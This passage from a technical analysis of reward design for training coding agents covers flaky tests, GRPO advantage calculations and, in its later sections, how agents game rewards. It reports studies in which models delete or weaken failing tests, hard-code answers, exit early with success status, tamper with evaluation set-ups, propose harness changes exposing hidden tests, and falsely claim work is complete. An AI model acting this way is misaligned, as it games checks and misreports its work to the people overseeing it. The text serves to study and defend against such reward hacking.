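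These false penalties also weaken the penalty for a real regression. In the suite with 1,000 tests, undamaged code already loses 0.063 on average, so the flat penalty lowers the expected reading by only about 0.037 more when a first real regression occurs. The flat penalty was meant to keep a single regression noticeable in a large suite, but flaky tests remove most of that effect.

The outcome reward has the same weakness. It rejects a correct solution 9.5% of the time with 100 such tests and 63% of the time with 1,000, while the expected pass fraction is 0.999 in both cases.

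On a curated benchmark, the true flake rate must be far lower than 0.1% per test. At 0.1%, with about 120 tests per task, roughly 30% of correct patches would get inconsistent verdicts over three runs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* found two inconsistent verdicts in 1,929, which suggests a per-test rate around a hundred times lower. Larger suites and newly generated tasks could easily be worse.

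The cap on the reward for whole repositories, which lets an agent gain from slow repairs, can also penalize it for failures it didn't cause. If a network failure makes 50 tests fail in one probe and pass in the next, the agent loses 0.6 and regains only 0.3.

### One flake in a group of failures

Suppose eight rollouts fail with equally good code, and the reward includes the final reading. They should all get an advantage of zero. If one test flakes in one of them, that rollout's reward is lower by some amount δ. The group mean falls by δ/8, and the standard deviation is δ × √(1/8 × 7/8) = 0.33δ. GRPO therefore gives the unlucky rollout an advantage of

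(−7δ/8)/(0.33δ) = −2.65

and each of the others +0.38. The size of δ cancels, so a flake in one test out of 8,903 has the same effect as one in ten. (Xu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation in their GRPO runs, which gives −2.47.) Under the leave-one-out method, the unlucky rollout gets −δ, or −0.01 with 100 tests, before any weight on the potential.

Such groups would be common. With 100 tests that each fail spuriously 0.1% of the time, there is a 55% chance that at least one of eight final readings includes a spurious failure. With five tests that each pass 90% of the time, the eight readings differ in 98.5% of groups. A filter that discards groups with identical test counts would keep nearly all of them.

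The closest experiment is Wang's run with a random potential, which lowered success even though the agent couldn't control it.

Difficulty weights can amplify a flake even without that division. Suppose all eight final patches fail the same hard test, and one of them also fails a flaky test. CodeLift groups the seven identical patches and counts the eighth separately. The hard test then has difficulty 1 and the flaky test 0.5, so the flaky test carries a third of the total weight. The patch that failed the flaky test scores 0 and the others score 0.33. The flake lowers that patch's score by 33 times as much as it would under the pass fraction, where the drop would be 0.01.

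Under the outcome reward, most of the noise from flaky tests doesn't affect failed groups, because a rollout that already fails gets the same reward if it fails another test. The noise mainly harms solved groups. If one of eight correct solutions fails because of a flaky test, its advantage is −2.65 under GRPO and −1 under the leave-one-out method.

### Training with unreliable verifiers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifiers that make mistakes. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while wrong acceptances that a model could learn to trigger often caused its real performance to stall or collapse. The survey found no studies that trained agents on long tasks, so all its evidence comes from simpler settings.

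Gupta and Joshi measure a verifier's quality by J, which is 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. If errors depend only on whether the solution is correct, subtracting the group mean leaves a learning signal that is J times its normal size. J is 0.905 when flaky tests wrongly reject 9.5% of correct solutions, and 0.37 when they reject 63%. In a mixed training set, the model would therefore learn less from tasks with large suites than from tasks with small ones.

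*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this with unit tests by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using GRPO with groups of eight, and altering the pass-or-fail result at random. The model reached a success rate of 20.8% with correct results. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances. It learned nothing at J = 0 and collapsed when J was negative. The run with mostly wrong rejections is a fair approximation of the suite with 1,000 slightly flaky tests. The model still learned in that run, but its final success rate was nearly a quarter lower than with correct results.

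*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also used unit tests for its coding experiments. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of rollout groups kept the best validation score within two points of the normal run, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Flaky tests resemble the second case, since they usually affect one rollout at a time. The difference makes sense under GRPO. When every rollout in a group has the same reward, reversing all the rewards leaves the advantages at zero, whereas reversing one creates a large false signal.

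The other experiments used mathematics rather than tests. Gupta and Joshi summarise results from Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard set of problems, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion by training on wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A wrong key penalises the same correct answer every time, so it is more like an unfair test than a flaky one.

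Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, show why it matters whether the agent can influence an error. They trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When a similar error worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. An agent might likewise ignore a flake that it can trigger only occasionally, but a reliable way to make tests pass without fixing the code would be much more dangerous.

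These experiments all altered a final reward rather than adding noise to a potential or to rewards for individual steps, so the calculations for step rewards have not been tested directly.

### Repeating tests or removing them

The next table compares remedies for the example with five tests that pass 90% of the time. It shows the noise in the reward for an edit that changes nothing:

| Remedy | Standard deviation | Cost |
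|---|---|---|
| One run per probe | 0.0095 | None |
| Average of 4 runs | 0.0047 | 3 extra full runs per probe |
| Average of 16 runs | 0.0024 | 15 extra full runs per probe |
| Rerun failed tests once and accept a pass | 0.0031 | Only the failed tests |
| Remove the five tests | 0 | Repeat runs before training, and five unguarded behaviours |

At the speeds Cui and colleagues logged, three extra runs per probe would add 88 seconds of testing to a bug-fixing rollout and 6.8 hours to a whole-repository rollout. If the tests run while the agent works, the extra testing is practical for bug-fixing rollouts but not for whole-repository ones.

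Rerunning only the failures takes much less compute than averaging four runs and reduces the noise more. But it can hide intermittent failures, since a test that now fails half the time passes 75% of the time under this rule. It also works badly for order-dependent tests, which may pass alone and fail in the full suite. An immediate rerun won't help if a server is still down.

Majority voting is stricter, but it has to apply to each test separately. *Large Language Monkeys* ran flaky suites 11 times and accepted a solution if the whole suite passed in most runs. That works when a correct solution usually passes. In the suite with 1,000 tests, a correct solution passes only 37% of runs, so this vote would accept it 18% of the time, while voting on each test first would accept it almost always.

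Retries can also weaken the filtering of tasks before training. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) is a collection of over 365,000 training tasks. According to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, its pipeline retries a task's human-written fix up to ten times if it fails. If one pass is enough, a task whose fix passes one run in five will get through 89% of the time, and its tests will then reject four in five correct solutions during training. *REAP* (2026), which builds benchmark tasks from real use of coding agents, uses warm-up runs to absorb temporary failures and judges the task by a final run. This helps with cold starts but not with tests that remain flaky.

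Removing flaky tests eliminates their noise and adds no overhead during training, but the agent can then break the behaviours they covered without a penalty. A task whose only fail-to-pass test is flaky has to be removed too. The list of stable tests should come from repeated runs on the original code and the human-written fix, and should not change during a rollout. If tests are instead dropped for giving inconsistent results on the agent's code, an agent that introduces a race condition can cause the removal of the test that would have caught it.

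Predicting flakiness from the test code would avoid the repeat runs, but *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that the high scores of three such detectors depended on shortcuts in their data and lenient evaluation. It recommends estimating how likely a test is to fail in a given environment. A training program already collects some of the data for this, because every rollout of a task starts from the same code. Running the tests on that code before the first edit would give 16 sets of results for a group of 16 rollouts.

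Timeouts need a separate rule, because a test run that stops early can make Φ drop to zero. Yuan and colleagues counted 0.8 to 0.9 command timeouts per rollout with containers and 0.3 to 0.4 with their lighter sandbox, so the infrastructure affects how often commands time out, though not all of these timeouts involved tests. The program can rerun a probe that times out and count the tests as failures only if the second run also times out, in which case the agent's code may contain an endless loop.

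Extra runs are most useful in the final grading, because an error there changes the outcome reward, whereas an error in an intermediate reading cancels in the total. At the same 0.1% flake rate, rerunning failed tests once would cut the share of correct solutions wrongly rejected from 9.5% to 0.01% for 100 tests, and from 63% to 0.1% for 1,000.

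## When the agent can change the test suite

The calculations so far assume that the agent can't alter the tests. But a repository's tests are ordinary files, and an agent that can edit the code can usually edit them too. If the training program computes Φ by running whatever tests are in the agent's workspace, the agent can raise Φ without improving the code.

Suppose the workspace has ten tests and eight of them pass, so Φ = 0.8. All of these changes earn reward:

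| Change | Tests passing | Φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code behind both failing tests | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Delete both failing tests | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Add ten trivial tests | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Add a hundred trivial tests | 108 of 110 | 0.98 | +0.18 |

Deleting the failing tests earns the same reward as fixing the bugs and takes far less work. Adding trivial tests never brings Φ to 1, but it reduces the penalty for breaking a test later. Breaking one test lowers Φ by 0.05 in a suite of 20 tests, compared with 0.10 in a suite of 10.

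The agent can't repeat these tricks for more reward, because Φ depends only on the current files. Removing the trivial tests loses the reward earned by adding them. Unlike the share of passing tests, a raw count has no upper limit. If the potential for whole repositories counted every passing test in the workspace, each trivial test would earn 0.1. Even with the cap of three gained tests per step, four steps of adding trivial tests would earn 1.2, more than the outcome reward for a complete solution. Cui and colleagues avoid this by counting only a fixed set of acceptance tests.

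The workspace's own tests would be a poor measure of progress even for an honest agent. The fail-to-pass tests usually aren't there at the start, because the developers wrote them along with the fix. In the earlier task with 100 required tests, the workspace would hold 98 tests that all pass, so Φ would start at 1. An agent that first wrote a test to reproduce the bug would lower Φ to 98/99 and lose about 0.01. Fixing the bug would only restore that loss, so the agent would earn the same for writing the test and fixing the bug as for doing nothing.

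### Honest changes to tests

Some test edits are legitimate, so a training program can't treat every one as cheating. If an issue requires a function to raise an error where it used to return an empty result, any test that expects the empty result has to change. Deleting a failing test can also be legitimate. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs, in which developers deleted newly failing tests more often than they repaired them. They usually deleted a test because the code it tested no longer existed.

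Coding agents edit tests often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, 37% of 1,259 fixes changed at least one test file. Of those 472, 56% added tests, 25% modified existing ones, 19% did both, and only three removed tests. However, these fixes were contributions to real projects, where people can review changes, and the agents weren't being rewarded for how many tests passed.

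Honest test maintenance aims to match the test suite to the intent of a code change, not merely to make the tests pass. This is the stated aim of *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark for updating tests after a code change, which compares the agent's tests with the ones the developers wrote. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites a benchmark result in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. A potential based on the workspace's tests wouldn't correct this, because updating a test that already passes earns no reward.

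Tasks built from accepted changes avoid most of the problem, because a test that the correct fix should break is on neither list of required tests. The training program can then ignore all of the agent's test edits and score only the code, but the agent gets no reward for maintaining tests well.

### What the agent keeps

Test files are part of the repository's state, so a potential that depends on them still meets the theorem's first condition. What the theorem guarantees depends on which tests decide the outcome reward and on what happens to the potential at the end of the rollout. The next table gives the total reward for three rollouts of the ten-test task, with γ = 1 and the potential at full weight. Protected tests are copies that the agent can't change.

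| Tests that decide the outcome | Terminal potential | Submit the untouched code | Delete the failing tests | Fix the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tests | Zero | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Protected tests | Kept | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| The edited suite | Zero | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With protected tests and a terminal potential of zero, the agent earns 0.2 for the deletion, then loses the potential of 1.0 when it submits. It gets the same total reward as an agent that submitted the unchanged code, so the best policy is still to fix the bug.

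Learning can still go wrong along the way if the algorithm credits each step mainly with its own reward. If the agent deletes the tests ten turns before it submits, the loss at submission reduces the credit for the deletion only from 0.20 to 0.13 under Cui and colleagues' backward credit. In a group where every rollout fails, the outcome advantage is zero, so nothing offsets that credit. A learner that keeps value estimates initially values broken code with its failing tests deleted as highly as solved code, and it has to visit such states repeatedly to correct this.

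If the program keeps the terminal potential, the gain from deleting tests is permanent. A failed rollout still can't outscore a successful one, but tampering can reverse the order of the failures. Take the made-up group from earlier, in which four rollouts fail with 9, 8, 7 and 4 of ten tests passing. Suppose the last one deletes its six failing tests, which raises its Φ from 0.4 to 1. With λ = 0.25, the leave-one-out advantages change like this:

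| Tests passing before any deletion | Advantage without tampering | Advantage when the last rollout deletes its failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| 8 of 10 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| 7 of 10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 of 10 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The rollout with the worst code now gets the most encouragement. GRPO would give it +1.34 however small λ is.

An agent that learned to delete tests this way in every rollout would always end at Φ = 1. Each rollout's reward would then be its outcome reward plus the same constant, so groups in which every rollout fails would again provide no training signal. Tampering would therefore remove the extra signal that justified keeping the terminal potential, and the agent would still delete tests.

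The problem is most serious when the outcome reward is computed on the edited suite. Deleting the failing tests is then one of the optimal policies that the theorem preserves. If the agent can fix the bug in one attempt out of twenty but can always delete the tests, trying to fix it earns an average outcome reward of 0.05 and deleting earns 1. Shaping doesn't create this incentive, but it can help the agent discover deletion. Under the outcome reward alone, the agent gains nothing until both failing tests are gone. With shaping, deleting the first one earns about 0.09, because the share of passing tests rises from 8/10 to 8/9.

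### How often agents alter tests

Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reported how often one of its own models took shortcuts on training tasks. An automated review went through each rollout's commands, file inspections, test runs and edits. The model solved 60.0% of the tasks overall, and the results for some of the flagged behaviours were:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Solved when present |
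|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Rollouts that tampered with the tests or the evaluation set-up succeeded less often than average, while those that retrieved a solution succeeded more often. The tampering may have mostly failed to affect the final grade, or the model may have resorted to it on tasks it was already failing. Both explanations may be true, and these figures aren't enough to separate them.

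Even a rate of 3.7% would affect many training groups. If such rollouts were spread evenly over tasks, 26% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one. For rollouts that tamper with the evaluation set-up, the figure would be 50%.

However, tampering is probably not spread evenly. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight frontier models on nine hard programming problems with defective tests. In some, the checker rejected valid answers, and in others the test data was wrong. Each model attempted each problem five times, for 360 attempts in total. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the model hard-coded an answer or modified the test files, even if its solution was correct. A language model inspected the final code, and a separate audit checked for changed test files.

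The models hacked the reward in 85 attempts (23.6%), hard-coding answers in 50 and editing test files in 35. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across the problems with defective tests and was close to zero on nine comparison problems with correct tests. The 23.6% average overstates the rate for frontier models in general, because Gomez first screened out six models that hacked in fewer than 8% of attempts. The problems also came from programming contests, not repositories. The contrast between defective and correct tests is the stronger result, and Gomez cites support for it from *ImpossibleBench*, in which frontier models exploited deliberately impossible tasks up to 76% of the time.

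This pattern is a problem for a potential that the agent can influence. When a task's tests reject correct solutions, every rollout fails, so if the terminal potential is kept, it alone determines what the update reinforces. A tampered Φ would therefore have the most effect on the tasks where models are most likely to tamper. Such tasks aren't rare, given how often Liu and colleagues found overly strict tests.

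### Scoring a fixed list of protected tests

The fixed list of required tests described earlier, in which a missing result counts as a failure, already stops the simplest tricks. Deleting the two failing tests or adding trivial tests leaves the score at 8 of 10, and deleting a passing test lowers it to 7. Xu et al. and Cui et al. both define their scores over fixed lists like this.

The rule also covers a program that stops before all the tests have run. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code repositories, lists exiting early with a success status as a known way to game such rewards. A grader that relies on the overall exit status would accept this, but one that needs a separate result for each named test would count any test without a result as a failure.

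But a fixed list of names doesn't protect the contents of the tests. An agent could keep a test's name but weaken its check, which would raise the score from 8 to 9 of 10. The program therefore has to run its own copies of the tests. Xu and colleagues do this in a separate evaluator and tell the agent that the necessary test changes have already been made and that it shouldn't modify any tests.

A separate evaluator isn't enough if it applies the agent's edits to the test files. It has to remove those edits or restore its own copies of the files afterwards. Shared helper code and test settings need the same protection, because changing either can alter the result of a test whose own file is unchanged. But a developer can't protect every file this way, because some settings files also contain things that a legitimate fix may need to change.

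The evaluator must also run the agent's code, often in the same process as the tests. Hiding the tests until then makes it harder, but not impossible, for the agent to write code that interferes with them. Grading every probe this way also protects the intermediate values of Φ, which matters when the algorithm credits individual steps.

### Rejecting edits during the rollout

While the agent is working, Cui and colleagues' program also rejects any action that modifies a protected test file or moves the repository to a different commit. The program restores the files and applies a penalty.

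The penalty is 0.25, the same as for a malformed tool call and more than the 0.2 an agent can earn by fixing every fail-to-pass test. The program also undoes the edit, so the agent gains nothing from Φ.

However, the penalty is small compared with some outcome advantages. If only one of 16 rollouts solves the task, every step in the successful rollout gets an outcome advantage of +1. An attempt to edit a protected test in that rollout would have a total advantage of about +0.75, so training would reinforce the attempt even though the program blocked it. If 15 of the 16 rollouts succeed, the same attempt in a successful rollout gets about −0.18. To discourage tampering consistently, a developer could give the offending step a fixed negative advantage regardless of the rollout's outcome.

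The reward also doesn't distinguish a formatting mistake from an attempt to change the tests, because both receive the same penalty. A count of rejected edits would show whether tampering becomes more common during training, but Cui and colleagues don't report one. The rule covers only files that someone has marked as protected, and it can't detect ordinary source code written only to satisfy a test.

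### Checking the grader before training

Hu and colleagues put much of their effort into the period before training. Their agents produce data files and other outputs, and the grading code is never in the workspace, so there is no suite to edit. The remaining risk is that the grader accepts something it shouldn't. Each new task has to pass eight automatic checks, and several of them would also be useful for ordinary test suites:

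- Fourteen attempts to game the task, such as empty output and copied input, must all score 0 with both the final grader and the progress scorer.
- Damaging the part of a correct result that a reward component is meant to measure must lower that component.
- Changes that don't affect the meaning of a correct result must leave the grade unchanged, and plausible but outdated results must fail.
- The final grader, the progress scorer and two reference solvers must share no code, and the two solvers must produce identical results.

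Keeping the final grader separate from the progress scorer matters especially for shaping, because if one program computes both the outcome reward and Φ, a single exploit raises both. With separate programs, an exploit of the progress scorer may still fail the final grading. But Hu and colleagues keep the terminal potential, so such an exploit could still earn up to 0.25.

For a repository task, the equivalent check would run known shortcuts through the grader before training and reject the task if any of them gained reward. The check couldn't require the untouched code to score 0, because its pass fraction is already near 1, but no shortcut should score higher than the untouched code. Such checks cover only strategies someone has thought of. Fourteen failed attempts are evidence against those fourteen strategies, but training may generate thousands of rollouts that try others.

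### When the surrounding program can change too

An agent reaches the repository through a harness, the program that gives it instructions, interprets its commands and returns the results. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed both the model and the harness during training. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, read records of earlier rollouts and rewrote parts of the harness to improve results. A revised harness could also expose the hidden fail-to-pass tests by copying them into the agent's instructions.

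Chen and colleagues turned off access to the hidden tests in the original harness, barred the second model from changing the training framework, and added an audit that rejects revisions that try to restore access. In a separate search with the agent's weights frozen, the audit rejected all six proposed revisions for trying to restore access. The researchers also inspected the code of five harnesses accepted in the main run and found no access to the tests. They point out that this inspection doesn't rule out other channels, and that six rejections are too few to estimate how often such attempts occur. Still, the rejections suggest that a model asked only to improve results will readily propose using the tests.

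Their training reward depends heavily on the pass fraction, so access to the tests would have been valuable. Apart from a length penalty, it is

1.5 × (0.9f + 0.1g) + up to 0.175 for working habits

where f and g are the shares of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that pass. The habits include running a test command after the first edit, which earns 0.075. That is as much as the reward for keeping half of the pass-to-pass tests working.

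Before each update, Chen and colleagues' program discards groups whose rollouts all have the same score, which it reads from a field that the harness fills in. The original harness put only the pass fraction there, but some later versions put in the whole reward, including the points for working habits. A group could then stay in the update because its rollouts had different habits, even if their test results were identical. Chen and colleagues document this and don't describe it as reward hacking, but rewriting the harness changed which groups the model learned from. A stricter design would compute every score used in training outside any code that the agent or its harness can change.

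### Code written to satisfy particular tests

Protecting the tests doesn't stop an agent from writing code that handles only the cases they check. Qwen Team found this in 30% of rollouts, making it the most common test-related shortcut they measured, and Gomez found more hard-coded answers than test edits. The step that introduces such code earns the full reward for a fix, as do shortcuts that pass loose test suites.

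Hiding the tests helps because an agent can't easily target cases it hasn't seen, but the pass-to-pass tests are usually visible in the repository, and the issue often describes the failing case. A developer can also compute Φ from some of the tests and use the rest only in the final grade. If seven of ten tests determine Φ and all ten determine the outcome, an agent that special-cases the seven raises Φ to 1 but fails the final grade. As with deleted tests, the agent keeps the reward for raising Φ only if the training program doesn't set Φ to zero at the end of the episode.

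Instructions reduce the behaviour but don't eliminate it. Cui and colleagues tell agents that write whole repositories not to substitute hard-coded test answers for working code. Gomez measured how much such wording helps when the model itself doesn't change:

| Added to the basic set-up | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction | 16.9% |
| A channel for reporting defective tests | 15.0% |
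| A written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting channel | 5.3% |

On its own, the policy reduced hard-coded answers from 50 to 12 but test edits only from 35 to 23. With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking altogether, and the share of problems solved stayed about the same. The reporting channel probably helps because it gives the model something useful to do when the tests are wrong. These results didn't involve training, so it's unclear whether the effect would persist in training that still rewarded passing defective tests. Gomez notes that OpenAI has proposed changing that reward to give agents credit for identifying a broken task and stopping safely.

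The other option is to examine how the agent reached its result. Qwen Team points out that tests on the final code can't establish whether the agent used legitimate means. The team therefore filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests and added a monitor that reviews the agent's behaviour during the rollout. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of solutions that involved hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two rates add up to all solved tasks, the ordinary success rate fell from about 69% to 61% even though the agent produced more clean solutions. The hacking included retrieving existing solutions, so the figures don't isolate the effect on test tampering or special-casing.

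An agent can also learn to exploit a judge. In an early pilot, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of test results and a judge's scores. Within ten training steps, its rate of falsely presenting work as complete rose from 31% to 78%.
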